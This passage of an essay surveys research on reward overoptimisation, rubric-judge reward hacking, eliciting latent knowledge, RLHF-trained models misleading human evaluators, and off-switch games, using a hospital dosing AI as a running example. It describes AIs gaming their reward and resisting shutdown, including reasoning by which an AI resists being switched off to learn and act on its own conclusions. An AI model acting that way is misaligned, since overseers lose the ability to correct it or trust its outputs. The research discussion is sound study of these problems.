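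Doubling the distance with best-of-n takes a far larger search. The divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so if the gain peaked at 100 candidates, it would not vanish until about 5 million. Reinforcement learning can move much further because each step starts where the last one ended. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula to searches of up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

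Imitations held up better when they were larger and trained on more comparisons. Those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Penalising the language model for moving away from its starting point had only the same effect as stopping training early. It did not improve the gold score at a given distance from that starting point, although the team warned that this result might depend on their settings.

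Random error alone would not explain the fall. If the imitation's score were the gold score plus independent, bell-shaped noise, part of any gain from optimisation would be noise, but the gold score would still rise. If the noise varied as much as the gold score, half of every gain in the imitation's score would be a gain in the gold score. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to outputs unlike those the imitation had learned from. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the imitation keeps giving them higher scores even after extra length has stopped helping.

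The experiment shows that a system trained to satisfy a simulated judge can stop satisfying the judge being simulated, even when that judge applies one standard without error. It doesn't show how soon this would happen with people. Human judges contradict themselves, and the imitations may have resembled the gold model more than they would resemble a person, because they shared its architecture. Gao and colleagues also point out that their design leaves out the difference between what people approve of and what they want.

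### What newer experiments add

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and asked how much more comparisons would help. Their answer is that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the imitation and K is the divergence the developer allows. Whichever is smaller sets the limit. In their main experiment, M ranged from 600 to 300,000. That is 500 times as much data, but it raises the square root of log M by only 40%. For the smallest imitation, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the exact curve is uncertain, but both curves mean steeply diminishing returns. The developer should also let K grow only as fast as log M, because optimising any harder exploits errors that the comparisons were too few to correct.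 Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work, so the true judge in this line of research is still a model.

Collecting new feedback as the system changes also helps less each time. Under Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning, splitting training into k rounds, each with a newly trained preference model, adds a gain proportional to log k, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining on updated human feedback slows the decline, with smaller gains each round.

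The same decline can occur when a rubric judge supplies the reward. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested how well agreement measured beforehand predicts how such a judge behaves in training. They compared two judges, the cheap GPT-4o-mini and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, with a panel of three leading models. They then trained a language model against each judge and, every 25 steps, checked the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met. They counted a new mark as wrong if all three panel models rejected it.

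| Training judge | Field | Agreement with panel before training | Wrong new credits during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 83% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 76% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Before training, GPT-4o-mini gave undeserved credit on about 10% of the medical criteria. By the end, most of the new credits it gave were undeserved. Training doesn't explain the whole difference, because a criterion whose verdict has just changed is more likely to be borderline than one picked at random. But this would not explain the rise from 39% to 65%. The rise was about as large when Mahmoud and colleagues trained models two and four times the size.

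Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, such as giving full credit to an answer that met only part of a criterion, but the weaker one made about seven times as many. The judge's own score could not show when training was going wrong, since it was highest at or near the end of every run. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained against the weaker judge lost a quarter of its improvement between steps 200 and 450.

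Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a similar split in *Rubric Dropout*. They too trained against GPT-4o-mini and had a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the same answers. On medical questions, the training judge's score climbed to 72%, while the stronger judge's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell more than 21 points from its peak. The two studies aren't fully independent, because they share an author and a source of rubrics.

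*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise. Noise changes from one verdict to the next, but a bias rewards the same irrelevant feature every time, so training can reliably teach the system to supply it. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) distinguish bias from errors due to ignorance. A judge that misses a wrong calculation because it can't do the sum has made an error of ignorance, but it has a bias if it misses the mistake in a confident answer and would have caught it in a plain one. Their benchmark tests for 12 biases, including preferences for length and an assured tone.

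To keep the model from relying on any one criterion, Yang and colleagues removed a random 30% to 50% of the criteria from the reward at each training step. Late in training, this raised the stronger judge's average score by up to two points on medical questions and seven on science questions for their largest model. It reduced the decline but did not stop it, and the science score still fell by 16 to 18 points.

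One objection is that these studies only show one model disagreeing with another. Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias in the stronger judge would shift its whole curve but could not make it turn downwards. They concede that the judge's errors might change as the answers change, which would weaken the argument. Mahmoud and colleagues checked their panel against human graders and found that agreement between the two was within the usual range for agreement between people.

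*Better Call Reward* (2026) avoids the problem by using legal questions with known answers. After training, the model's accuracy on 320 unseen questions had fallen by 43 percentage points. It got 141 questions wrong that it had got right before training, and only four right that it had got wrong. Its answers had become longer and sounded more like a lawyer's. Accuracy on a smaller test set fell from 50% to 44% to 33% over the first three checkpoints, so stopping training early would not have helped much.

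A stronger judge doesn't fix a bad rubric either. Even with GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge, Mahmoud and colleagues found that strong models preferred the trained system when they used the rubric, but preferred the original system when they compared the answers without it. The trained system's answers were more complete, but less accurate, relevant and concise. The criteria mostly rewarded answers for including more content, so even a judge that applied them perfectly would have rewarded the same changes.

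### Reporting the facts or predicting the observer

Making a simulator better at predicting what an expert would say doesn't correct the expert's own mistakes. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) examines this problem with an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions. People judge the predicted footage, a model learns to predict their judgements, and the AI carries out a sequence that the model rates highly. Some sequences protect the diamond, but others produce equally good footage while letting a thief swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera.

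To predict the footage after a swap, the AI must somehow have taken the swap into account. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to train a *reporter*, a part of the AI that uses the AI's own calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" The obvious way to train it is on simple situations in which people are sure of the answer, but two very different reporters would pass that training. One, the *direct translator*, works out what the AI's calculations imply about the diamond and puts it in human terms. The other, the *human simulator*, predicts what a person watching the footage would conclude and gives that as its answer.

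The hospital could face the same difficulty. Suppose the dosing AI also predicts blood tests, and one patient's results make sense only if someone entered her weight in pounds as though it were kilograms. The chart looks normal, so the pharmacist would approve the dose. A direct translator would say the dose is unsafe, while a human simulator would say it is safe. The two could give the same answer on every chart with the correct weight.

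Training can only compare a reporter's answers with the available labels. If people label the simple cases correctly, the human simulator and the direct translator both get a perfect score, and more cases of the same kind won't distinguish them. If people make mistakes, the human simulator scores higher, even though it is the wrong reporter. With five wrong labels in 1,000, it matches all 1,000, while the direct translator matches only 995.

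Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to improve the data. In one, a person operates the vault, tries to fool the others, and labels the results truthfully. A reporter that imitated an ordinary observer would then fail, because the operator knows about tricks the observer would miss. But a reporter could still pass by imitating a more thorough observer, who checks for every trick a person might think of. That reporter would give wrong answers when the AI found a trick no person could think of. Labels from a source other than human judgement could distinguish it from a truthful reporter, but such labels don't exist for the cases that people can't understand.

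Christiano and colleagues want methods that work in the worst case, so they look for any plausible case in which a method fails. This argument therefore doesn't show that training will usually produce a human simulator. They think it's plausible that translating the AI's own understanding is the most natural way to answer, and say it isn't obvious which reporter training would produce.

Making the human simulator perfectly accurate would not make it safer. A perfect simulator of the pharmacist approves every overdose she would have approved, and an AI searching for answers that the simulator approves will find the ones that would fool her. If the bad 1% are answers she would rate highest, the earlier arithmetic applies unchanged.

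### Real evaluators can be misled too

If the pharmacist would approve the overdose anyway, phoning her wouldn't protect the patient. The argument therefore seems to count against real verdicts as much as simulated ones, and there is evidence that people are vulnerable in this way.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual method of training against a preference model. For the questions, they tried two preference models, one trained on general chat preferences and one on people's evaluations of answers to such questions. For programming, the reward was whether the program passed the two simplest available tests. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college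 students, then had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program.

| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, task evaluations | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
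| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed, so the extra approval was mostly undeserved. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained system's work and wrote slightly more tests of their own, so the evaluators weren't being lazy. The systems had learned to defend wrong answers more coherently and to write faulty programs that were harder to read.

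Before training, the programming reward would have looked like a good simulator, because its correlation with the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between evaluators. Nobody had told the system to mislead anyone. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded it for answers that were actually correct, its accuracy improved and its remaining mistakes fooled people far less often. This suggests that flaws in the reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself.

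The study covers two tasks, with models of 7 billion parameters and evaluators who gave essentially yes-or-no verdicts under time pressure. It doesn't show that a specialist given an afternoon would do as badly. In the reading task, the hurried verdicts were measured against answers from groups of three to five people with no time limit, which were treated as correct.

A real verdict can still add something because the pharmacist can inspect the case afresh, for instance by having the patient weighed again. But people who can inspect a case can still be fooled, as Wen and colleagues' programmers were even though they could run any test they liked. Christiano and colleagues treat a person who visits the vault as one more sensor and worry that a sufficiently capable AI could interfere with that person too.

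She can also ask a question nobody planned. If the AI's explanations have grown longer and more confident over the past month, she may wonder why and look up what happened to the patients. The choice of question matters a lot, because in the rubric experiments, asking which answer was better gave the opposite result from asking which criteria each answer met.

The pharmacist can also change her standards. If new research showed that an antibiotic damages hearing at doses she used to approve, she could start rejecting those doses the next morning, while a simulator trained on her last four years of decisions would keep approving them. But a pharmacist who clicks through 100 approvals in ten minutes provides none of these benefits, even though her verdicts are real.

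### Modelling what the evaluator believed

Another response is to keep the feedback of misled evaluators but interpret it differently. In an early experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. Ordinary training would reward the hand for hovering there. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes treating the approval as a judgement of what the evaluators believed they saw. If they thought the hand had grasped the ball, their approval is evidence that they value grasping.

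Their theory describes behaviour by its *features*, meaning the properties a person cares about. It distinguishes the features that are present from those that the evaluator believes are present:

actual value = sum of (feature as it really is × value of that feature)

feedback = sum of (feature as she believes it to be × value of that feature)

Suppose the pharmacist cares about whether a dose is safe and whether the AI explains it clearly, each scored 1 if present and 0 if absent. She gives 12 points to an answer she believes is safe and clear, and 10 to one she believes is safe but unclear. Safety must then be worth 10 points to her and clarity 2. If the dose in the first answer was in fact unsafe, that answer is worth only 2 points by her own values, so training should give it a reward of 2 rather than 12.

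This works only if her beliefs vary enough. If every answer she scored had seemed both safe and clear, the 12 points could mean 10 for safety and 2 for clarity, or the reverse. The clear but unsafe answer would then be worth either 2 or 10. Lang and Forré prove that this ambiguity disappears when the evaluator's beliefs, taken together, span, in the linear algebra sense, all the combinations of features that can really occur.

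The theory assumes that the values of separate features add up. The pharmacist might object that a clear explanation makes an unsafe dose worse, because a nurse is more likely to trust it. Adding "clear and unsafe" as a third feature would handle this, but someone has to think of it first. The basic version also assumes that we know everything about how she forms her feedback except her values. Lang and Forré acknowledge that nobody has such a description of a real person. They show that a substitute will do if it can express whatever the true description could, and suggest building one from the internal representations of a large AI model. This proposal is preliminary, and they have not tested it in experiments.

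Knowing what the pharmacist wants also doesn't show whether a dose is safe. In the robot experiment, the computer running the simulation has a record of where the hand really was. But when the system's behaviour is too complicated for anyone to check, correcting the pharmacist's feedback requires a reliable report of the facts, which Christiano and colleagues were trying to obtain.

A mistaken model of her beliefs could even do harm. Suppose she approves an unusually high dose because she knows the patient is about to have dialysis, which removes the drug from the blood. If the model attributes the dose to her overlooking the patient's failing kidneys, it will classify a sound decision as a mistake, and the AI will be trained to override it.

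## If a system can predict its overseer's verdict, should it still ask?

At three in the morning, the dosing AI can have the ward phone the pharmacist before anyone gives the drug. Even if the AI can already predict that she would approve, the ward might have two reasons to wake her. It might want information, since she may know something about the patient or give an answer the AI didn't predict, though the call yields less information as the AI's predictions improve. It might also want her permission, which a prediction doesn't provide, however accurate it is.

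### Acting on predicted approval

Paul Christiano, who helped formulate the problem of the diamond in the vault, has proposed agents that would rarely need to ask their overseer. In *Approval directed agents*, an agent called Arthur estimates how highly his overseer, Hugh, would rate each possible action if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh doesn't normally rate anything, so he can oversee many agents at once. The imagined Hugh can also spend hours on a decision that the real one has no time for, with assistants and powerful computers to help him.

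The drawback is that Arthur takes only actions that look good to both it and Hugh. In chess, it would play the moves Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the best ones. But Christiano expects such an agent to fail gracefully. If Hugh rated actions carelessly, Arthur would do careless work, and Hugh would soon notice unless he had approved of actions that hid the problem. Experiments by Wen and colleagues give some reason to doubt this, because their systems learned, without being asked, to make wrong answers harder to detect.

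Christiano acknowledges that an agent, Arthur, that maximises Hugh's approval might find actions that Hugh rates highly by mistake. He proposes that Arthur also choose the steps of its own reasoning by predicted approval, because he thinks Hugh would not approve of a search for Hugh's errors. He thinks the most important open question is probably whether anyone can build an intelligent agent like this without introducing goal-directed behaviour inside it.

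Even an accurate prediction can leave out what the overseer knows. In one of Christiano's examples, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and that its overseer, Hugh, knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur crosses. If Hugh instead gave −100 for crossing a bridge that collapses and 0.9 for waiting needlessly, crossing would have an expected rating of about zero and Arthur would wait. Christiano uses the example to explain how Hugh should rate actions, but it also shows the value of asking. The second set of ratings makes Arthur wait at a bridge that is almost certainly safe, but if it asked Hugh, it could cross whenever the bridge was safe.

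Christiano also advises that, when the stakes are high, Hugh should sometimes make Arthur consult the real Hugh even if Arthur correctly knows what he wants. Otherwise, Arthur won't ask when it wrongly believes it knows. Suppose the dosing AI is confident of the pharmacist's answer on 900 of 1,000 doses and is wrong about nine of those. If it calls her only when unsure, she will hear about the other 100 doses and none of the nine. If it must also call about a random tenth of the confident cases, she has a 61% chance of hearing about at least one of the nine. Most of these extra calls will only confirm the prediction, but they also serve as a random audit. For the most dangerous drugs, the hospital could require a call every time.

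### Christiano and Yudkowsky on replacing the overseer

In 2015, Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), debated how much a real overseer adds. They discussed a "genie", an AI that carries out people's short-term instructions and consults them along the way. Christiano proposed turning it into a "pseudo-genie" that consults people only occasionally, at random, and otherwise predicts what they would say and acts as if they had said it.

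His motive was practical. People can't approve every decision a fast system makes, and the problem grows when the system relies on other systems that also need approval. If each decision requires ten consultations, and each of those requires ten more, three levels produce 1,000 questions for people to answer.

Christiano made two claims about the pseudo-genie. The weak claim was that it would fail catastrophically only if it made an inaccurate prediction or the original genie would have failed catastrophically too. The strong claim was that, if the overseer behaves sensibly, the inaccurate prediction would have to be one that "seems obviously and badly wrong". The weak claim is nearly true by definition, since a system that always predicts the overseer's answers correctly will do what it would have done after hearing them. The strong claim matters more in practice, because developers can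 hope to prevent obvious errors.

Yudkowsky (2015) accepted the weak claim "so long as nothing goes wrong", then described several things that could. One is that if the pseudo-genie predicts 99 answers and then asks a real question, the overseer knows nothing about the previous 99. A pharmacist who had approved each of a patient's sedatives might refuse the next one because of the total, but she might allow it if she didn't know about the others. The system can give her a summary, but then her answer depends on what the summary includes.

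Yudkowsky also questioned what counts as an obvious error. In his example, a person can look inside ten barrels and the AI can't. The first nine contain red balls, and each time the person says "red". The tenth contains white balls, but the AI predicts "red" again. The person sees a glaring mistake, but the prediction was reasonable given the earlier answers. So even if a system makes only errors that are reasonable given its data, its overseer may find some of them outrageous. He saw such cases as the reason to keep people involved.

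His next objection concerns errors that are small in any one round. Suppose the overseer would say something important in one round out of 100. Silence is the best prediction for each round, but 100 rounds of silence could be a disaster. On the ward, the remark might be "Why are so many patients on this antibiotic?" If the pharmacist has an independent 1% chance of asking this in each case, there is a 63% chance that she will ask it at least once in 100 cases. A simulator that always outputs her most likely response will never ask it, even though it can match her in 99% of cases.

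Yudkowsky expected Christiano to reply that the remark becomes more likely the longer the overseer has been silent, so a good predictor would eventually include it. This helps only late in the process. If she is certain to ask exactly once in 100 cases, and is equally likely to do so in any of them, silence remains the more likely prediction until case 99, when the chance that she asks reaches one half. If there is no final case, and harm builds up slowly over a million predicted rounds, asking might never become as likely as silence.

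A system can also make this kind of error within one decision. Yudkowsky imagined a system that relies on a person to check its work from ten angles. If she misses any given problem 60% of the time, the most likely result of each check is that she finds nothing. But if her misses are independent, she will catch at least one problem 99.4% of the time. He thought this exact case was unlikely, because people's misses tend to be correlated, and worried more about small errors that accumulate over time.

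One remedy is to predict probabilities rather than just the most likely answer. Christiano suggested training a model to flag any instruction with at least a 1% chance of drawing a vigorous objection from the person. This would catch many rare objections, provided the objection is to a particular instruction and the model has information suggesting that the objection is possible. It would be less useful for predicting a remark about a pattern across 100 cases that are each unobjectionable. Christiano also conceded that something might go wrong if the system optimised its plans to avoid being flagged.

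By the end, they agreed on more than the tone of the exchange suggests. Christiano accepted that no predictor is always right. He said his claim depended on solving the problem of making good enough predictions about people, and that even the strong claim was far from perfect reassurance. Yudkowsky mostly agreed, as long as "good enough" meant actually accurate, not just reasonable given past data. He thought that if a genie could predict all its instructions with known reliability, converting it would take much less work than building it had. But he doubted that the AI systems people ought to build could make such predictions at the most critical moments. Christiano thought mistakes about people would mostly be harmless, because even a crude model of someone can predict that she won't order her own death.

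The exchange shows that a simulator could have 99% fidelity on single verdicts and still fail to reproduce the one intervention that justifies having a pharmacist as overseer. Developers would therefore need to test it on long sequences of cases as well as on individual ones.

### What a question is worth

How much an AI gains by asking depends on how uncertain it is. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) analysed this with a simple model in which a robot wants to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the human decide whether to switch it off. The human knows how good the action would be for her, and in the basic version she allows it only if it benefits her.

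Let U be the value of the action to her, with switching off worth zero. The gain from asking is

E[U × chance that she allows it] − max(E[U], 0)

where E means the expected value. Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. If the robot acts without asking, the expected value is 8 − 4 = 4. If it asks, the human permits the good action and blocks the bad one, which is worth 8. The gain from asking is therefore 4. The same calculation for other levels of confidence gives:

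| Chance that the action is good | Best result without asking | Result of asking | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 (switch off) | 5 | 5 |
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 1 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.2 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot's gain from waiting for the human is never negative when she decides rationally, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The robot gains because her choice depends on the value of the action. If she pressed the switch at random, the robot would never gain by waiting for her.

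The proof leaves out the downside of asking, and even a modest one changes the result. If waking the pharmacist counts as a loss of 0.5 on this scale, the AI should call when it is 95% sure but not when it is 99% sure, with the threshold at 97.5%. When the AI can predict her answer with certainty, the call gains nothing, so any loss from calling is a reason not to do it.

Now suppose the AI has a simulator of the pharmacist. For simplicity, assume that she is always right, that 80 of every 100 doses are good, and that the simulator matches her 95% of the time on good and bad doses alike. The simulator will approve 76 good doses and one bad one, and reject four good doses and 19 bad ones. After an approval, a call could prevent harm in one case out of 77, so the call is worth 20/77, or 0.26. After a rejection, a call could rescue four good doses out of 23 rejected, so it is worth 40/23, or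 1.74.

If the penalty for a call is 0.5, the AI should phone the pharmacist about the simulator's rejections but never about its approvals. She would hear about every good dose the simulator rejected, but not about the bad one it approved. This policy is correct given these numbers, but if the simulator's approvals later became less reliable, the hospital could not learn this from her answers. This is another reason to follow Christiano's advice to consult the real overseer when the prediction seems certain.

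People also make mistakes, and a confident AI has less reason to tolerate them. If the overseer misjudges a fraction e of both good and bad actions, asking about the 80% action is better than acting as long as e is below one third. For the 99% action, e must be below about 2%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. They conclude that designers need to represent the AI's uncertainty accurately, because an overconfident AI will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that a robot with no uncertainty will disable its switch when the human is only partly rational.

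The AI may also know things that the overseer doesn't. Suppose the AI can see that a patient is about to have dialysis, but the pharmacist at home can't. She will sensibly reject a high dose that the AI knows to be right. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that, in situations like this, an AI may have an incentive to disable its off switch even if the human is perfectly rational. It also finds that giving the human more information, or the AI less, doesn't always make the AI more willing to defer. If the AI can tell the pharmacist about the dialysis, it should do so when it asks.

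### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about the human's preferences only by letting her decide. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this as an important limitation, since a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then make its own decision. *The Veto Variable* (2026) likewise concludes that deference depends on where the AI can get information as well as on how well calibrated it is. A simulator of the overseer is another source of information about the overseer's preferences.

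MIRI has developed this worry into the problem of *fully updated deference*. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it with an AI that is supposed to do whatever people want, but considers only three possibilities: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When it starts making blue paperclips, its programmer shouts and lunges for the switch. The AI infers that blue paperclips were wrong and that people are equally likely to want red paperclips or yellow staples.

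If the AI now picks one of these theories, it will get half of the possible value on average. Suppose that people left to themselves would achieve 60% of what the AI's theories count as ideal. Letting the programmer switch it off is then better than picking a theory now, but the AI can do better still by resisting, finding out which theory is right, and acting on it. If finding out is easy, this will achieve nearly 100%. None of the AI's theories describes what people actually want, and asking them about colours will never add one that does.

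An AI that expects to learn more later may also see a reason to avoid being switched off now. Uncertainty therefore makes it defer only while deferring is the best way to learn. Once it has learned all it expects to, it has no further reason to defer, even if its conclusions are wrong.

Astral Codex Ten also published a reply from Stuart Russell, who helped develop the off-switch game. He objected that the AI in this story is certain of something false, which could happen only if its designers had given zero probability to everything people really want. If its picture of human preferences were wrong by only 0.1%, he argued, people would still get at least 99.9% of the possible benefit, probably far more than they could achieve unaided. He added that continuing to observe is an action people might object to, so the AI would have a reason to ask about that too, unless observing was guaranteed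 to be harmless.

Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops exploring when it no longer expects to find useful evidence, which may be well before it is certain. He also thinks that any learning rule anyone currently knows how to state would settle on something far from human values. A perfect rule would produce an AI that people never needed to switch off, but that AI still wouldn't let them switch it off. According to Astral Codex Ten, the disagreement depends on whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nothing can correct. Yudkowsky's position makes sense if it could, and Russell's makes sense if it couldn't.

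A simulator of the pharmacist could make this mistake on a small scale. She prefers schedules with fewer night doses because the night ward is short of nurses. A system might infer from her 12,000 decisions that she considers daytime doses medically better, which would fit every old case. If the hospital then hires more nurses and she begins to approve night doses, the system may attribute her new verdicts to tiredness. A system that gave the nursing explanation some probability would soon correct itself. Russell's reply is therefore strong when designers can list the plausible explanations, but weaker when they haven't thought of the right one.

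### Listening without obeying

The off-switch result also depends on assumptions about how the AI makes decisions. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) argues that an AI might not value information or might not trust the information it gets. I. J. Good's 1967 theorem shows that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation, but it assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain it will update its beliefs correctly. Some decision rules that give extra weight to the worst case can favour avoiding information, because evidence can mislead. An AI with limited computing power also can't be sure it will always update correctly.

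Neth's second point needs no unusual decision rule. An assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks its value to her lies somewhere between −10 and 90, with every value equally likely, so booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If Alice always reports her preference correctly, asking is worth 40.5, because she will veto the booking in the 10% of cases where she would dislike it. If she sends the wrong signal with probability ε, asking is worth

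0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

This falls below 40 when ε exceeds about 1.2%. Alice might mishear the question, lie, or be wrong about what she wants, so an error rate above 1.2% is quite plausible. The threshold is lower when Rob is more confident.

Neth grants that it looks acceptable for Rob not to defer to an unreliable Alice when Rob's starting beliefs are reasonable. But making the AI uncertain was supposed to spare designers from having to write down what people want, and if they can't do that, they probably can't write down the right starting beliefs about it either. One bad decision could also be irreversible, as in Russell's example of a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange.

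Neth also distinguishes deferring from learning. When Rob defers, it does what Alice says. If Rob could hear her answer and then do as it liked, listening would never make it worse off. With a 2% error rate, deferring is worth slightly less than 40, while listening is worth exactly 40 because Rob will book the hotel whatever Alice says. An AI that asks only for information may therefore ask every time and ignore every refusal.

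Some researchers don't rely on the AI's uncertainty. *The Oversight Game* (2025) models the interaction between a person and an AI without assuming that the AI is unsure of the person's preferences or trying to learn them. It also describes a framework by Nayebi (2025), which ranks the AI's objectives in strict order and provably satisfies criteria for accepting correction. *The Veto Variable* discusses Thornley's proposal for agents with no preference between running for a shorter and a longer time, which wouldn't need to be uncertain about their goals. A hospital could do something simpler and lock the drug cabinet until the pharmacist approves, which would work whether or not the AI expects to learn anything from the pharmacist.

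### Would have agreed, and did agree

If the rule requires the pharmacist's approval, could a reliable prediction of that approval satisfy it? Philosophers have discussed a similar question about contracts. In *A Theory of Justice*, John Rawls defended principles of justice by arguing that people would agree to them if they didn't know their own talents, tastes or position in society. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin replied in *The Original Position* (1973) that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all."

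An actual agreement is a reason to hold someone to its terms even if she misjudged her interests when she made it. Dworkin argues that a hypothetical agreement adds nothing to the reasons she would have had for agreeing. He imagines a poker game in which the players discover mid-hand that a card is missing. One player wants to abandon the hand, and another, who is about to win, refuses. Perhaps the second player would have accepted a rule that such hands be abandoned if someone had suggested it before the game. But this only draws attention to the rule's fairness, which is what should persuade him.

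It also matters when the person would have agreed. Suppose Dworkin would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday because he didn't know its value, but on Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. No court should force him to sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because he would have accepted on Monday. The same objection applies to a simulator trained on the pharmacist's past decisions, since her standards may have changed.

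Dworkin allows an exception for a doctor who finds a man unconscious and bleeding. If there is every reason to think the man would consent to a transfusion, this helps justify giving it, even if he later condemns the doctor after a religious conversion. He has lost nothing by not being consulted, because his will favoured the transfusion at the time.

The exception suggests that hypothetical consent is worth something, and Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, tries to work out what. He considers two objections. One is Dworkin's, that a power to permit something has its normal effect only if the person uses it. Enoch compares relying on hypothetical consent to telling a thirsty person that there would have been water under other conditions. The other objection is that hypothetical consent does no work of its own:

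1. The transfusion is permissible because the patient would consent.
2. She would consent because she wants to live and cares about her family and projects.
3. So the transfusion is permissible because of those reasons, and we can leave her consent out of the explanation.

Enoch thinks both objections fail in some cases. He notes that the argument may rely on two meanings of "because" when the patient's reasons would lead her to consent but don't count in favour of the treatment. A clearer case is an unconscious patient who would refuse blood on religious grounds, and whose doctor believes her religion is mistaken. The doctor may see no merit in her reasons, but the fact that she would refuse still seems to matter.

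Enoch explains this by distinguishing two things that actual consent can protect. *Sovereignty* is having the final say over what happens to you. *Nonalienation* is living a life that fits your own deep commitments. He argues that hypothetical consent can serve nonalienation but not sovereignty. A correct prediction that the patient would refuse blood can keep her treatment in line with her faith, but it can't give her the final say, because she hasn't expressed a decision.

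On this account, the pharmacist's predicted approval is a poor substitute for her real approval. She isn't the patient, so her deep commitments have little relevance to the treatment. The hospital requires her approval because it wants a qualified person to make the decision and answer for it, and a prediction can't show that she has done either. The prediction is still useful as evidence about the dose. Enoch similarly points out that people who ask what Jesus would do can treat the answer as a sign of what is right without thinking that it makes anything right.

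The hospital can use predictions without pretending that she approved each dose. She could sign a rule in advance that lets the ward give certain low-risk drugs whenever the simulator predicts she would approve. This would be a real authorisation of the procedure, though not of particular doses. It should have limits, because if the supplier replaced the model a month later, the ward would be relying on her agreement to something she had never seen tested.

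### Patients who cannot be asked

When patients can't speak for themselves, doctors often ask a relative what the patient would have wanted, which lawyers and ethicists call *substituted judgement*. The relative in effect simulates the patient's judgement. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in hypothetical situations and their surrogates tried to predict their answers. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did no better if the patient had chosen them or had discussed treatment preferences with them beforehand.

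Rid and Wendler later proposed a *patient preference predictor*, a statistical model that would estimate a patient's wishes from the preferences of similar people. Earp and colleagues (2024) suggested a personal version, using a language model trained on material such as the patient's own writing and past medical choices. Even a crude predictor could improve on 68%. If 75% of people wanted treatment in some situation, always predicting "yes" would be right 75% of the time, but it would be wrong about every patient who wanted to refuse. The personal version is meant to reduce this problem.

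All these accuracy figures come from people who were well enough to answer questions about imagined illnesses. They might answer differently if they were really ill, and a patient who never recovers can't confirm the prediction. The figures are therefore fairly good evidence of how well a surrogate or model predicts what people say in advance, but weaker evidence of how well it predicts what they would want once ill.

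A more accurate predictor also wouldn't settle who should decide. Suppose a patient has signed a form naming her daughter as her proxy. She may have expected her daughter to predict her wishes accurately, or she may have trusted her to make a hard decision and wanted to leave it to someone who would live with the result. In Enoch's terms, naming a proxy is an exercise of sovereignty. If the hospital overruled the daughter because a model was more accurate, it would use a prediction of the patient's wishes to set aside her actual choice of proxy. The daughter could still consult the model, just as she might ask an old friend of her mother's. The case for following the model is much stronger when the patient named nobody and has no close relatives.

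### Machine judges

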